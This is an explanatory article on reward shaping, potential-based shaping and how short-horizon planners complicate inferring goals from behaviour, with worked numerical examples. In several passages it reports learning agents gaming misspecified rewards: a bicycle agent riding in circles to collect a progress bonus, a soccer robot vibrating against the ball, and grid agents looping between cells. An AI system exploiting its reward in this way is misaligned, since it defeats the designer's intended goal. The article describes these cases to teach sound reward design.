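# Reward shaping and the identifiability of reward functions under receding-horizon control

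## Rewards, planning horizons and inferring goals from behaviour

In reinforcement learning and control engineering, a reward function assigns a number to each action an agent can take in each situation, and the agent's task is to maximise the total over time. The agent may be a robot, a game program, an animal or a person. Engineers often work instead with costs, which are negative rewards. In receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control (MPC), the controller uses the reward function to plan a few steps ahead, takes the first step and plans again, rather than working out the whole future. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with an agent's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it.

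A controller that plans only a short way ahead can behave like a far-sighted agent with a different reward. This is a problem for anyone trying to infer the intended reward (the reward function that expresses what the agent, or the person it serves, wants for its own sake), because behaviour may be their only evidence.

### States, actions and values

The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). In *Between Imitation and Intention Learning*, MacGlashan and Littman define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities T(s'|s, a) of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a, s'), which gives the number the agent receives for that step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount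 factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards from every state.

For example, suppose a machine is either worn or sound, and at each step its owner either runs it or services it. Running it earns 1 if it is worn and 6 if it is sound, and leaves it worn in both cases. Servicing it earns nothing and leaves it sound. The discount factor γ is ½, which is a steep discount but keeps the arithmetic short.

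What is a worn machine worth? The value function V*(s) is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from state s under the best policy. The Q-function Q*(s, a) is the same sum when the agent first takes action a and only then follows the best policy. The Bellman equation connects them:

V*(s) = max over a of Q*(s, a), where Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γV*(s')]

Here E stands for the average over the states that may come next. The equation replaces a sum over an endless future with a condition relating each state's value to those of the states that may follow it, and only one set of values satisfies it. For the machine, these values are V*(worn) = 4 and V*(sound) = 8. Servicing a worn machine gives 0 + ½ × 8 = 4, while running it gives 1 + ½ × 4 = 3. Running a sound machine gives 6 + ½ × 4 = 8, while servicing it gives ½ × 8 = 4. The best policy therefore alternates between servicing and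 running. The advantage of an action, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), measures how far the action falls short of the best one. Running the worn machine has an advantage of −1, and an optimal action has an advantage of zero.

### Planning with a short horizon

A planner with horizon h counts only the next h rewards. MacGlashan and Littman define its values by the same recursion, started from nothing:

V^0(s) = 0

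V^h(s) = max over a of E[R(s, a, s') + γV^(h−1)(s')]

The quantity inside the maximum is Q^h(s, a). Under the receding-horizon policy, the agent takes the action with the highest Q^h in its current state, discards the rest of the plan, observes the new state and plans again with the same h.

| Horizon h | Best action when worn | V^h(worn) | V^h(sound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | service | 3 | 6.5 |
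| 3 | service | 3.25 | 7.5 |
| no limit | service | 4 | 8 |

An owner with h = 1 compares a reward of 1 for running the worn machine with 0 for servicing it, so never services it. That policy is worth 2 from the worn state, half of what the machine could yield. With h = 2, the plan includes the reward of 6 from a sound machine. Servicing is then worth 3 and running 1.5, so the owner services the machine and acts optimally from then on. The two-step values are still well below the true ones, but the choice of action depends only on their order.

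A planner with a fixed deadline can act differently from a receding-horizon planner given the same numbers, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the workshop closes for good after three steps and the machine starts out worn. The owner services the machine in the first step, runs it for a reward of 6 in the second, and runs it worn for a reward of 1 in the third, because no later step remains that could benefit from a service. The receding-horizon owner with h = 3 does the same for two steps but then services the machine again, since his plan always covers three steps. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, that the best policy for a finite-horizon problem usually changes with time. Engineers do build controllers with such policies. *A software framework for embedded nonlinear model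 predictive control* (2018), for example, demonstrates one with a shrinking horizon, which brings a system to its target in finite time. A receding-horizon controller instead applies one unchanging rule from state to action (given a fixed way of breaking ties), so it makes sense to ask which reward would lead a far-sighted agent to follow that same rule.

MPC stops counting rewards at h mostly to limit computation. As Reiter and colleagues explain, the full problem asks for the best policy over an infinite future, averaged over all random outcomes, and in general nobody can solve it. MPC solves a smaller problem from the current state only, and the available computing power typically limits how long the horizon can be.

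The other reason is that errors in the planner's model of the world accumulate along the plan. *HaM-World* (2026) tested this with a controller that plans inside a learned simulation. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, returns on three of the four were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the controller's standard six-step horizon, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as much computation. *POMRL* (2022) reports a related effect for planners that use the discount factor γ to set how far ahead they look, with an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ). The best effective horizon was shorter when the model was built from fewer observations.

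Planning further ahead may not help, even with a perfect forecast. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) defines an effective planning horizon, the length beyond which further information about the future adds no profit. For the machine, this horizon is two steps. A short horizon is thus often a sensible engineering choice, and replanning makes it more robust than it looks. In *An Outsider's Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht points out that the controller observes the actual result of each step before planning the next, so it can correct for noise and for much of the error in its model.

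A planner can still account for what happens beyond its horizon by using a terminal value, which is an estimate of the value of everything after the plan ends. The planner adds it at the last planned state, in place of V^0 = 0 in the recursion above. In cost terms it is a terminal cost. If the estimate equals V*, a one-step horizon is enough, because the owner compares 4 for servicing with 3 for running, as in the Bellman equation. Even with an inaccurate estimate, the one-step owner acts optimally as long as the estimated value of a sound machine exceeds that of a worn one by more than 2 and less than 12 (the true gap is 4).

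Reiter and colleagues explain that an accurate terminal cost permits a shorter horizon, while its accuracy matters less when the horizon is long. Many long-horizon controllers set the terminal cost to zero. Recht gives the example of a 2012 controller that kept a simulated humanoid upright with no terminal value and a poor model. Some lookahead can still help when the terminal value is learned. In one environment in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a five-step planner clearly outperformed a one-step planner, but a nine-step planner performed about as well as the five-step one.

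The same design turns up in game programs. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, compares MPC with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which searches through moves and countermoves and then has a neural network score the positions where the search stops. That score is a terminal value. (He adds that the long search probably contributes more to the strength of such programs than the network does.)

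### From behaviour back to reward

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave the field its standard problem, which is to find the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether a controller's optimal behaviour reveals the coefficients of its cost function. They also explain that the reward function is useful even when the policy is known, because it supports predictions about what the agent will do when the environment changes, while the policy covers only the environment in which it was recorded. Skalse (2025) remarks in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong reward that reproduces the behaviour may be perfectly adequate for copying an agent, but it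 is not adequate for learning what the agent wants.

Any such inference requires a behavioural model, which is the observer's assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions. The simplest model assumes that the agent acts optimally over the whole future. Even then, the problem is ill-posed. If the reward R is zero everywhere, every policy earns zero, so every policy is optimal, including the one the observer recorded. A constant reward c has the same effect, since with γ = ½ every policy is worth 2c. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that the zero reward remains consistent with the agent's behaviour however many environments the observer tries.

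One can exclude the zero reward by assumption, since an agent with no preferences is of no interest, but much ambiguity remains. Suppose an observer knows that servicing a machine earns nothing and wants to infer the other two rewards, p for running it when worn and r for running it when sound, both non-negative. She sees the owner alternate between servicing and running. If he is far-sighted, she can infer only that r is at least 3p. The true pair (p, r) = (1, 6) fits, and so do (1, 4), (0, 1) and (1, 600).

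More observation of the same kind would not narrow down the reward. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the policy and the transition probabilities completely, and she still cannot identify the reward. They attribute this to the difficulty of separating immediate rewards from future ones. An owner who services his machine may want the 6 that follows, or he may just like servicing machines.

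A reward function is identifiable up to a set of transformations when behaviour determines it except for changes in that set, which no amount of data can rule out. Temperature scales are roughly similar, because physical facts about warm and cold leave the zero point and the size of a degree to convention. Skalse formalises this by treating the behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. Two rewards belong to the same class if the function maps them to the same policy. An observer with unlimited data can find the right class but cannot tell which reward in it is the agent's. The classes depend on the behavioural model, so calling a reward "identifiable" means little without stating how the agent is assumed to act.

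Some members of a class differ only in notation. Amin and Singh give the example of four states with rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) or (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1). Subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns the first list into the second without changing how any agent would act in any environment. They call this ambiguity representational and regard it as superficial. They call ambiguity experimental when the rewards would lead to different behaviour in some other environment, and new environments can reduce it. If each service of a worn machine in the workshop succeeds only half the time, a far-sighted owner now services it only if r is at least 5p. An owner with rewards (1, 6) therefore keeps servicing worn machines and one with (1, 4) stops, so the observer can tell them apart. In Amin and Singh's setting, where rewards depend only on states, an observer who can choose environments freely can remove all the experimental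 ambiguity. Rewards that also depend on actions leave more ambiguity, and the full set that fits a given policy is harder to describe.

So far we have assumed that the owner is far-sighted. The observer might now watch an owner who runs the worn machine for ever. If she assumes he counts the whole future, she must conclude that r is at most 3p, meaning that he gets little out of a sound machine. But the owner with h = 1 behaves the same way with the original rewards of 1 and 6. Her conclusion follows from her assumption, but it is wrong because she has mistaken his short horizon for a preference.

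Designers also change rewards on purpose, adding a shaping reward to guide an agent. One family of such additions, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the optimal policy of a fully far-sighted agent unchanged. How does the same addition affect a planner that counts only the rewards from its next h steps? And how much can an observer infer about the designer's intended reward from that planner's behaviour alone?

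## The bicycle that rode in circles and the 1999 theorem on shaping rewards

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright while riding it to a goal. An agent rewarded only on arrival learns nothing about steering until it happens to arrive. In their first experiments they therefore also rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal, but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the extra reward whenever it headed towards the goal.

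This was a good policy for the reward they had written. The same thing can happen whenever a designer rewards an intermediate step toward a goal. Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), give the example of a soccer robot that receives a small reward for getting the ball. The robot may learn to vibrate against the ball and never try to score.

### How a loop can pay for ever

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the bicycle problem to a small numerical example. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for a step in the right direction. Rewards are not discounted. Suppose the road has three places, called far, middle and near. From near, the cyclist can either ride on to the goal or loop back to far.

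| Step | Original reward | Bonus for progress | Difference of potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| far to middle | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| middle to near | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| near to far | −1 | 0 | −6 |
| one whole lap | −3 | +6 | 0 |

With the bonus for progress, a lap earns 6 − 3 = 3, and riding straight from far to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 100 = 104. After 35 laps, the cyclist has earned 105, more than the direct ride earns, without reaching the goal. Even a cyclist who intends to finish always earns more by riding another lap first.

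The last column replaces the bonus with a difference of potentials. The designer assigns a number Φ to each place (−6 to far, −3 to middle, and 0 to both near and the goal), and a step from s to s' earns Φ(s') − Φ(s). Steps forward still earn 3, but looping back now earns −6. Around any closed loop, each place's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so the total is zero whatever numbers the designer chose. A lap therefore earns −3 overall, as it did before the designer added a bonus.

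### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which shaping rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged. For an MDP with finitely many states and a discount factor γ below 1, their answer has two halves:

- Sufficiency: if there is a potential function Φ such that F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for all s, a and s', then for every transition function T and every reward function R, the optimal policies for R + F are exactly the optimal policies for R.
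- Necessity: if there is no such Φ, then there exist a transition function T and a reward function R for which optimising R + F loses the optimal policy for R.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, as in ordinary utility theory. When γ = 1, the theorem also requires a final state that the agent cannot leave and where it earns nothing more. Every policy must reach that state with certainty, and Φ must be zero there.

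The sufficiency half of the theorem was not entirely new. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes updated in 2025, credits Porteus with a similar 1975 result, known as the transformation method. The necessity half gives potential-based shaping its special status, and is also the half people most easily overstate.

### Two proofs of sufficiency

The first proof follows the agent along any path s_0, s_1, s_2, … and adds up the discounted shaping rewards:

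[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + …

The term γΦ(s_1) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s_1) from the second, γ²Φ(s_2) cancels against the next bracket, and so on. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. After T steps, two terms are left:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

As T grows, γ^T shrinks to zero, and if Φ is bounded the whole left-hand term goes with it. The total is −Φ(s_0). That number depends only on where the agent started, so shaping moves the return of every policy from that state by the same amount and cannot change which policy is best. (A planner that stops counting after h steps keeps the term γ^h Φ(s_h), which does depend on what it does.)

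The cancellation holds over whole futures, not single laps. With γ = 0.9 and the same potentials, the steps of a lap earn 3.3, 3 and −5.4 in shaping reward, and their discounted sum is about 1.63. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this correction to the common statement that cycles generate no shaping reward. But the discounted total from far is −Φ(far) = 6 whether the bicycle rides laps forever (1.63/(1 − 0.9³)), rides straight to the goal (3.3 + 0.9 × 3), or stands still at far and earns 0.6 a step (0.6/(1 − 0.9)).

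The second proof works on the Bellman equation. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the average:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max over a' of (Q*(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

The first three terms in the bracket are the shaped reward R + F, so the equation is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with Q* − Φ in place of the Q-function. Only one function satisfies that equation, so the Q-function of the shaped problem is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action in state s, which leaves the best action unchanged.

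Φ does not have to be sensible. Suppose the machine that is either worn or sound, with γ = ½, has a potential of 0 when worn and 10 when sound. Servicing the worn machine now earns a reward of 5 instead of 0, and running the sound one earns −4 instead of 6. In the worn state, the Q-values remain 4 for servicing and 3 for running. In the sound state, they fall from 8 to −2 for running and from 4 to −6 for servicing. The owner still alternates between servicing and running, because the Q-value of the wrong action is still lower by 1 in the worn state and by 4 in the sound one.

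Klassen notes that the proof also works for any fixed policy, not only the best one. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the optimum under R + F therefore also falls 0.1 short under R, so shaping preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

### Why other bonuses can fail, and why they need not

To sketch the proof of necessity, suppose that F is not potential-based. We then look for two ways of doing the same thing that earn different bonuses.

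The easy case is a bonus F that depends on the action itself. Suppose the bonus for going from s to s' is larger by d for action a than for action b. We can then choose a world in which both actions lead from s to s' with certainty, and a base reward R that is d/2 for b and zero for everything else. The agent should take b under R, but it takes a under R + F because the extra bonus of d exceeds the base reward of d/2.

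If the bonus depends only on the two states, pick some state z and let the agent remain there once it arrives. Write B(s) for the total discounted bonus that an agent collects by going straight from s to z and staying. By the telescoping sum, any potential that produced F would have to equal −B(s). Since no potential produces F, this one must fail for some pair of states s_1 and s_2, which means that

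F(s_1, s_2) + γB(s_2) ≠ B(s_1)

The left side is the bonus for reaching z by way of s_2, and the right side is the bonus for going there directly. We can choose a world with exactly these two routes from s_1, where the base reward R is half the difference between the two bonuses for an agent that takes the route with the smaller bonus, and is zero otherwise. That route is optimal under R, but an agent that maximises R + F takes the other one.

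In both cases we chose the transitions and the base reward after seeing F, which is what "there exist" means in the theorem. Ng and colleagues make the same qualification in their abstract, writing that other transformations "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made". Someone who knows the environment has made such assumptions. For example, the bicycle's original bonus of 3 for progress and none for looping back is not potential-based, but with γ = 0.9 it does no harm, because endless laps are worth about 11 from far and riding to the goal is worth about 85. If the reward at the goal were 5 instead of 100, riding there would still be the best policy without the bonus, but with the bonus it would be worth only about 8, less than the laps.

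A designer who knows the task's transitions and reward may therefore use a bonus that the theorem does not cover. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, which includes more than potential-based shaping. Only potential-based shaping guarantees that these policies are preserved when the designer does not know the task. The necessity half of the theorem requires enough freedom in choosing transitions to construct a task where any other bonus changes the optimal policy. According to *Reward Shaping*, Jenner and colleagues proved a similar converse in 2022 under weaker assumptions about the transitions.

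### Assumptions that practice often breaks

The sum telescopes only if the shaping reward uses the same γ as the agent's objective. Engineers sometimes drop the discount from F because it causes trouble in training. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, did so with a simulated running robot, using Φ(s') − Φ(s) for an agent that discounted by 0.99. They report faster and more stable training and acknowledge that they gave up strict invariance. Their shaping reward equals the proper one plus (1 − γ)Φ(s'), so at every step the agent also earns 1% of the potential of the state it enters, which rewards it for being in high-potential states.

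Φ must also be bounded, which is guaranteed only when there are finitely many states. Suppose the states are places numbered 0, 1, 2, … in an endless row, with Φ = 2^n at place n and γ = ½. A step to the right earns ½ × 2^(n+1) − 2^n = 0, so an agent that walks right forever collects no shaping reward. An agent that stands still at place n collects a discounted total of −2^n. The total depends on the policy because Φ grows as fast as the discount shrinks it.

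The condition on the end of an episode causes the most trouble in practice. Most training runs consist of separate episodes, each of which stops when the agent reaches a terminal state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with a single decision. One action leads to a goal worth 100 and the other to a goal worth nothing. If the potential is 0 at the start, 10 at the good goal and 1,000 at the worthless one, then without discounting the agent compares 110 with 1,000 and chooses the worthless goal.

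In an endless process this would not happen. An agent that stayed in the final state g would receive a shaping reward of (γ − 1)Φ(g) at every step, and the discounted sum of these rewards is −Φ(g), which cancels what it gained on arrival. A simulator that restarts on arrival cuts off these later rewards, so the gain remains. Setting Φ to zero at every terminal state leaves no gain to cancel. Grześ calls this the necessary condition and contrasts it with the rule in his doctoral thesis, which set F to zero on the step into the goal. *A Unified Framework* states a slightly more general requirement, that a leftover term must not depend on the agent's actions, and treats zero potential as the standard way to meet it.

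Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as using the constant potential c/(γ − 1). This doesn't affect the optimal policy in a task that never ends, but it can change it in an episodic task, because an agent that receives a bonus on every step has a reason to avoid finishing.

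Researchers differ on how to set the potential when an attempt runs out of time. Müller and Kudenko set it to zero there too. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, treat the last state before a timeout like any other and accept a small error. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential. They also extend the guarantee to agents that see only part of their surroundings. The original theorem concerns policies that depend on the full state, but the telescoping sum holds along every path, regardless of what the agent could see.

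Finally, the theorem assumes a fixed potential Φ. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that policy invariance also holds when the potential changes over time, and in 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues used this result to turn arbitrary advice into shaping rewards. Their method learns a potential from the advice during training, and they claimed that this would preserve the optimal policy if the potential started at zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a flaw in the proof and showed that bad advice could make the agent settle on a worse policy. Nobody had noticed because the earlier experiments had tried only good advice. After Behboudian and colleagues added a correction term, the method was invariant, but good advice no longer sped up learning. Their own alternative leaves the reward unchanged and biases the agent's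 choice of actions towards the advice early in training, then gradually reduces that bias to zero.

### Shaping as a first guess at the values

The theorem compares the policies that agents might end up with and doesn't cover how they learn them. Designers use shaping to make agents learn faster, and shaping can greatly change how, and how soon, an agent finds the optimal policy.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what shaping does to one common kind of learner. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action. After taking action a in s, receiving r and arriving in s', it moves the estimate by a fraction α of the error

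r + γ max over a' of Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

Wiewiora compares two such learners. One starts from estimates Q_0(s, a) and receives the shaping reward F on top of r. The other starts from Q_0(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping. Suppose that both go through the same sequence of experiences and that, so far, each of their estimates has changed by the same amount, Δ(s, a). The shaped learner's next error is

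r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max over a' of [Q_0(s', a') + Δ(s', a')] − Q_0(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

and the unshaped learner's is

r + γ max over a' of [Q_0(s', a') + Φ(s') + Δ(s', a')] − Q_0(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a)

Because Φ(s') is the same for every action a', it can be taken out of the maximum, and the two expressions are equal. Both learners therefore make the same update. Neither has changed its estimates at the start, so by induction their changes agree at every step. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state, so they also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state. This includes the greedy rule, the ε-greedy rule (greedy with occasional random actions) and the Boltzmann rule, where the odds between two actions depend on the difference in their Q-values.

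So for these learners a potential is a first guess at the value of each state. Wiewiora advises people who store Q-values in a table to enter the guess there and skip the shaping, though shaping may still be useful when the states are continuous. He also warns, based on earlier work on goal-directed tasks, that if the initial Q-values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to first find the goal. Optimistic values reduce this to polynomial time in deterministic environments. A poor potential can therefore make learning far slower, even though it doesn't make the final policy wrong.

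Φ serves as a guess at the state values, so Ng and colleagues advise choosing it close to the true values, V*. With Φ = V*, every state in the shaped problem has value zero, and each action's expected shaped reward is its advantage. For the machine, servicing when worn and running when sound both earn 0, running when worn earns −1, and servicing when sound earns −4. Each action's expected immediate reward now includes the effect of its future consequences. Parr observes that value iteration, which computes V* by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation, then finishes in a single pass.

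V* is unknown before learning, so the 1999 experiments used rough estimates of it. In the first, an agent had to cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite one, and received a reward of −1 per step. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An attempted move towards the goal therefore makes about 0.8 cells of progress on average, so a cell d moves away is worth about −d/0.8. Ng and colleagues used this estimate as the potential, and also tried half of it, which is far from the true values. In the second experiment, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential combined the number of subgoals already reached with an estimate of the time needed, and they also tested a more finely tuned version. According to Khabibullaev and Dandekar, Ng and colleagues concluded that shaping can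 be useful even when Φ is far from V*.

### Later tests of learning speed

Shaping can fail even with the ideal potential, Φ = V*. Müller and Kudenko used this potential on a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the agent's initial estimate, which was the same for every action. Starting from 1 or from −1, the agent did not converge within 100,000 training steps. Starting from 0, it converged fast but took much longer to settle, and a starting value within 0.01 of zero fixed that too. The starting value matters because the shaped rewards are zero for optimal actions and slightly negative for the rest. An agent that starts from 1 lowers its estimate of each action it tries, so it has to try them all, perhaps several times. An agent that starts from −1 raises its estimate of the first mediocre action it tries and keeps repeating that action.

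They remedy this by shifting the potential by a constant so that it matches the initial estimates and the usual reward per step. On a smaller set of grid tests where only reaching the goal gave a reward, the matching shift was the only one that converged within 250,000 steps. When each step gave a reward of -1, the matching shift had mixed results. Some runs learned the task very quickly, but others kept returning to a spot where an earlier attempt had timed out. The shift required large negative potentials, and since the potential at the end of an attempt has to be zero, ending the attempt anywhere brought a large bonus.

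Jeon and colleagues studied a much harder problem, making a simulated humanoid run at commanded speeds. They started with basic rewards for tracking the commands and avoiding damage, then added terms for upright posture, body height and leg symmetry, either directly or as differences of potentials. They trained each version ten times. The potential-based version learned only marginally faster, but its results varied less from run to run, with a variance of 0.946 against 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 for the basic rewards alone. It also tolerated changes in the weights of the added terms from a tenth to ten times their tuned values, whereas direct rewards often spoiled the running.

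The body-height term shows the difference between the two forms. The designers chose a target of 0.60 metres by hand. Robots that earned the height reward directly ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, while those that earned it as a difference of potentials averaged 0.639. Direct shaping made the designers' guess part of the task, much as riding towards the goal became part of the task for the bicycle. Neither version strictly tests the theorem, because the agents were not guaranteed to reach an optimal policy and the shaping reward omitted the discount.

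Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) kept the exact formula and fixed their measurements and statistical tests in advance. Their agent crosses a 9-by-9 grid with a line of lava or a wall in the way, sees only a small window around itself, and earns a reward only at the goal. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal and another the length of the shortest open path. In the lava task, the shortest-path potential sped up learning, raising the area under the learning curve by 0.27 to 0.39 compared with no shaping and with the straight-line potential. With ten runs per condition, though, the weakest of these comparisons only just reached significance. The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit. The contrast with the humanoid is probably due to the base rewards. The running robot already received useful rewards at every step, so it had less to gain from guidance about the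 route.

They also deliberately repeated the 1998 mistake, giving the agent a bonus for each step that brought it closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. The agent failed to learn the task in all 20 runs. By their calculation, this is because moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells earns about 2.0 in discounted bonuses, while reaching the goal earns at most 1.

Proper shaping preserves the optimal policy, but it can still make learning less safe. The potentials are negative everywhere except at the end of an attempt, where they must be zero, so stepping into the lava earns a bonus. Halfway along the path that bonus is about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Dying is never optimal, because the shaping rewards over a whole attempt add up to the same total whether it ends in lava or at the goal. But early in training the agent has not yet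 learned what it loses by dying, and with the straight-line potential it fell into the lava more than twice as often during that period.

In the task with a wall and the smallest window, agents in several runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops, as the bicycle had, and never learned to reach the goal, although that potential is correct and the theorem applies. A negative potential yields a small positive reward at every step, even for turning on the spot, but this cannot fully explain the loops. They remained when Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential so that standing still was penalized.

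## A planner that sees only a few steps: a worked example

The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell covers agents that count rewards over the whole future. When a planner stops after h steps, the term γ^h Φ(s_h) remains. A small invented task shows the effect this term can have. The calculations use only elementary algebra and the definitions already given.

An agent is at a fork, S, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Going left gives a reward of 1 and leads to a dead end, L, where the agent stays forever and receives no further reward. Going right leads to R1 and then R2, with no reward for either step. The step out of R2 gives a reward of 10 and ends the task.

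The reward of 10 comes on the third step, so going right has a discounted return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, against 1 for going left. The true values are V*(S) = 8.1, V*(R1) = 9, V*(R2) = 10 and V*(L) = 0. A planner with h = 1 compares a reward of 1 on the left with 0 on the right. A planner with h = 2 compares the same totals, because its plan to the right stops at R2, one step before the 10. Both planners go left and get 7.1 less than the optimal return. Any planner with h = 3 or more goes right. Replanning doesn't help the first two, because no more reward is available once the agent reaches L.

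*Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) describes a similar case in which a simulated humanoid had to get up from the floor and received more reward the higher it raised its body. With a short planning horizon, it quickly sat up but did not find the sequence of movements needed to stand. If the left branch of the fork gave no reward, the two short-horizon planners would have no reason to prefer either branch. MacGlashan and Littman observe that receding-horizon controllers behave randomly in such tasks until the goal comes within the horizon.

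### Shaping as a terminal value

Suppose a designer adds a potential-based shaping reward to every step. Over a plan that visits s_0, s_1, …, s_h, the discounted shaping rewards telescope as before, and their sum is

γ^h Φ(s_h) − Φ(s_0)

Every plan starts in the current state, so Φ(s_0) is the same for all of them and cannot affect the choice. The planner therefore ranks its plans by

R_0 + γR_1 + … + γ^(h−1)R_(h−1) + γ^h Φ(s_h)

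where R_t is the original reward t steps ahead. This is the score that a planner would use if it had the original rewards and the terminal value Φ. When transitions are random, the same holds for the averages.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, prove that for every value a planner might add at the end of its plans, there is a potential-based reward with the same effect, and vice versa. A designer who shapes the reward of a short-horizon planner is therefore assigning values to the states at the edge of its plan, and those values may be wrong.

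If she chooses Φ = V*, the planner scores each plan by its rewards plus the true value of the state where it ends. The best such score is V*(S) whatever the horizon, so every horizon becomes optimal. With h = 1 the planner compares only the shaped rewards of the next step:

- left: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 8.1 = −7.1
- right: 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0

As with the machine, these are the advantages of the two actions. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) describes the same effect in terms of costs, where using V* as the potential gives the shaped problem a planning horizon of one.

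A rough potential would also work here, as long as Φ(R1) exceeds Φ(L) by more than about 1.11. But a bad potential can do harm even when the 1999 theorem applies. Let Φ(L) be 20 and let Φ be zero everywhere else. This potential is bounded and is zero at the end of the task, so the theorem applies. Going left now earns 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, and each further step in the dead end earns 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2. A far-sighted agent counts all of these penalties, which have a discounted total of −18, so going left is still worth 1 and the agent still goes right. A planner with horizon h counts only the first h − 1 penalties, so it values going left at 1 + 20 × 0.9^h.

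| Horizon h | No shaping: left / right | Φ = V*: left / right | Φ(L) = 20: left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 0 | −7.1 / 0 | 19 / 0 |
| 2 | 1 / 0 | −7.1 / 0 | 17.2 / 0 |
| 3 | 1 / 8.1 | −7.1 / 0 | 15.58 / 8.1 |
| 9 | 1 / 8.1 | −7.1 / 0 | 8.75 / 8.1 |
| 10 | 1 / 8.1 | −7.1 / 0 | 7.97 / 8.1 |
| no limit | 1 / 8.1 | −7.1 / 0 | 1 / 8.1 |

With shaping, every planner with a horizon of 9 or less goes left. Those with horizons from 3 to 9 went right without it, so shaping has made them worse. Planners with horizons of 10 or more still go right because they count enough of the later charges.

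Because the shaping sum telescopes, two plans that begin and end in the same states collect the same total shaping reward over h steps, whatever happens in between. Sorg and colleagues point out that an unrestricted reward can give such plans different totals. This doesn't help a planner that examines every branch up to its horizon, since V* at the end of each branch already corrects for everything beyond the horizon. Many practical planners, though, examine only a sample of the branches. UCT, a widely used tree-search method, averages over its samples, including early ones in which it tried poor actions. Its estimates therefore contain errors throughout the tree, while a terminal value acts only at the ends of the branches. In their experiments, Sorg and colleagues found that rewards tuned for a sampling planner could outperform both V* as a terminal value and the best terminal value they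 could tune.

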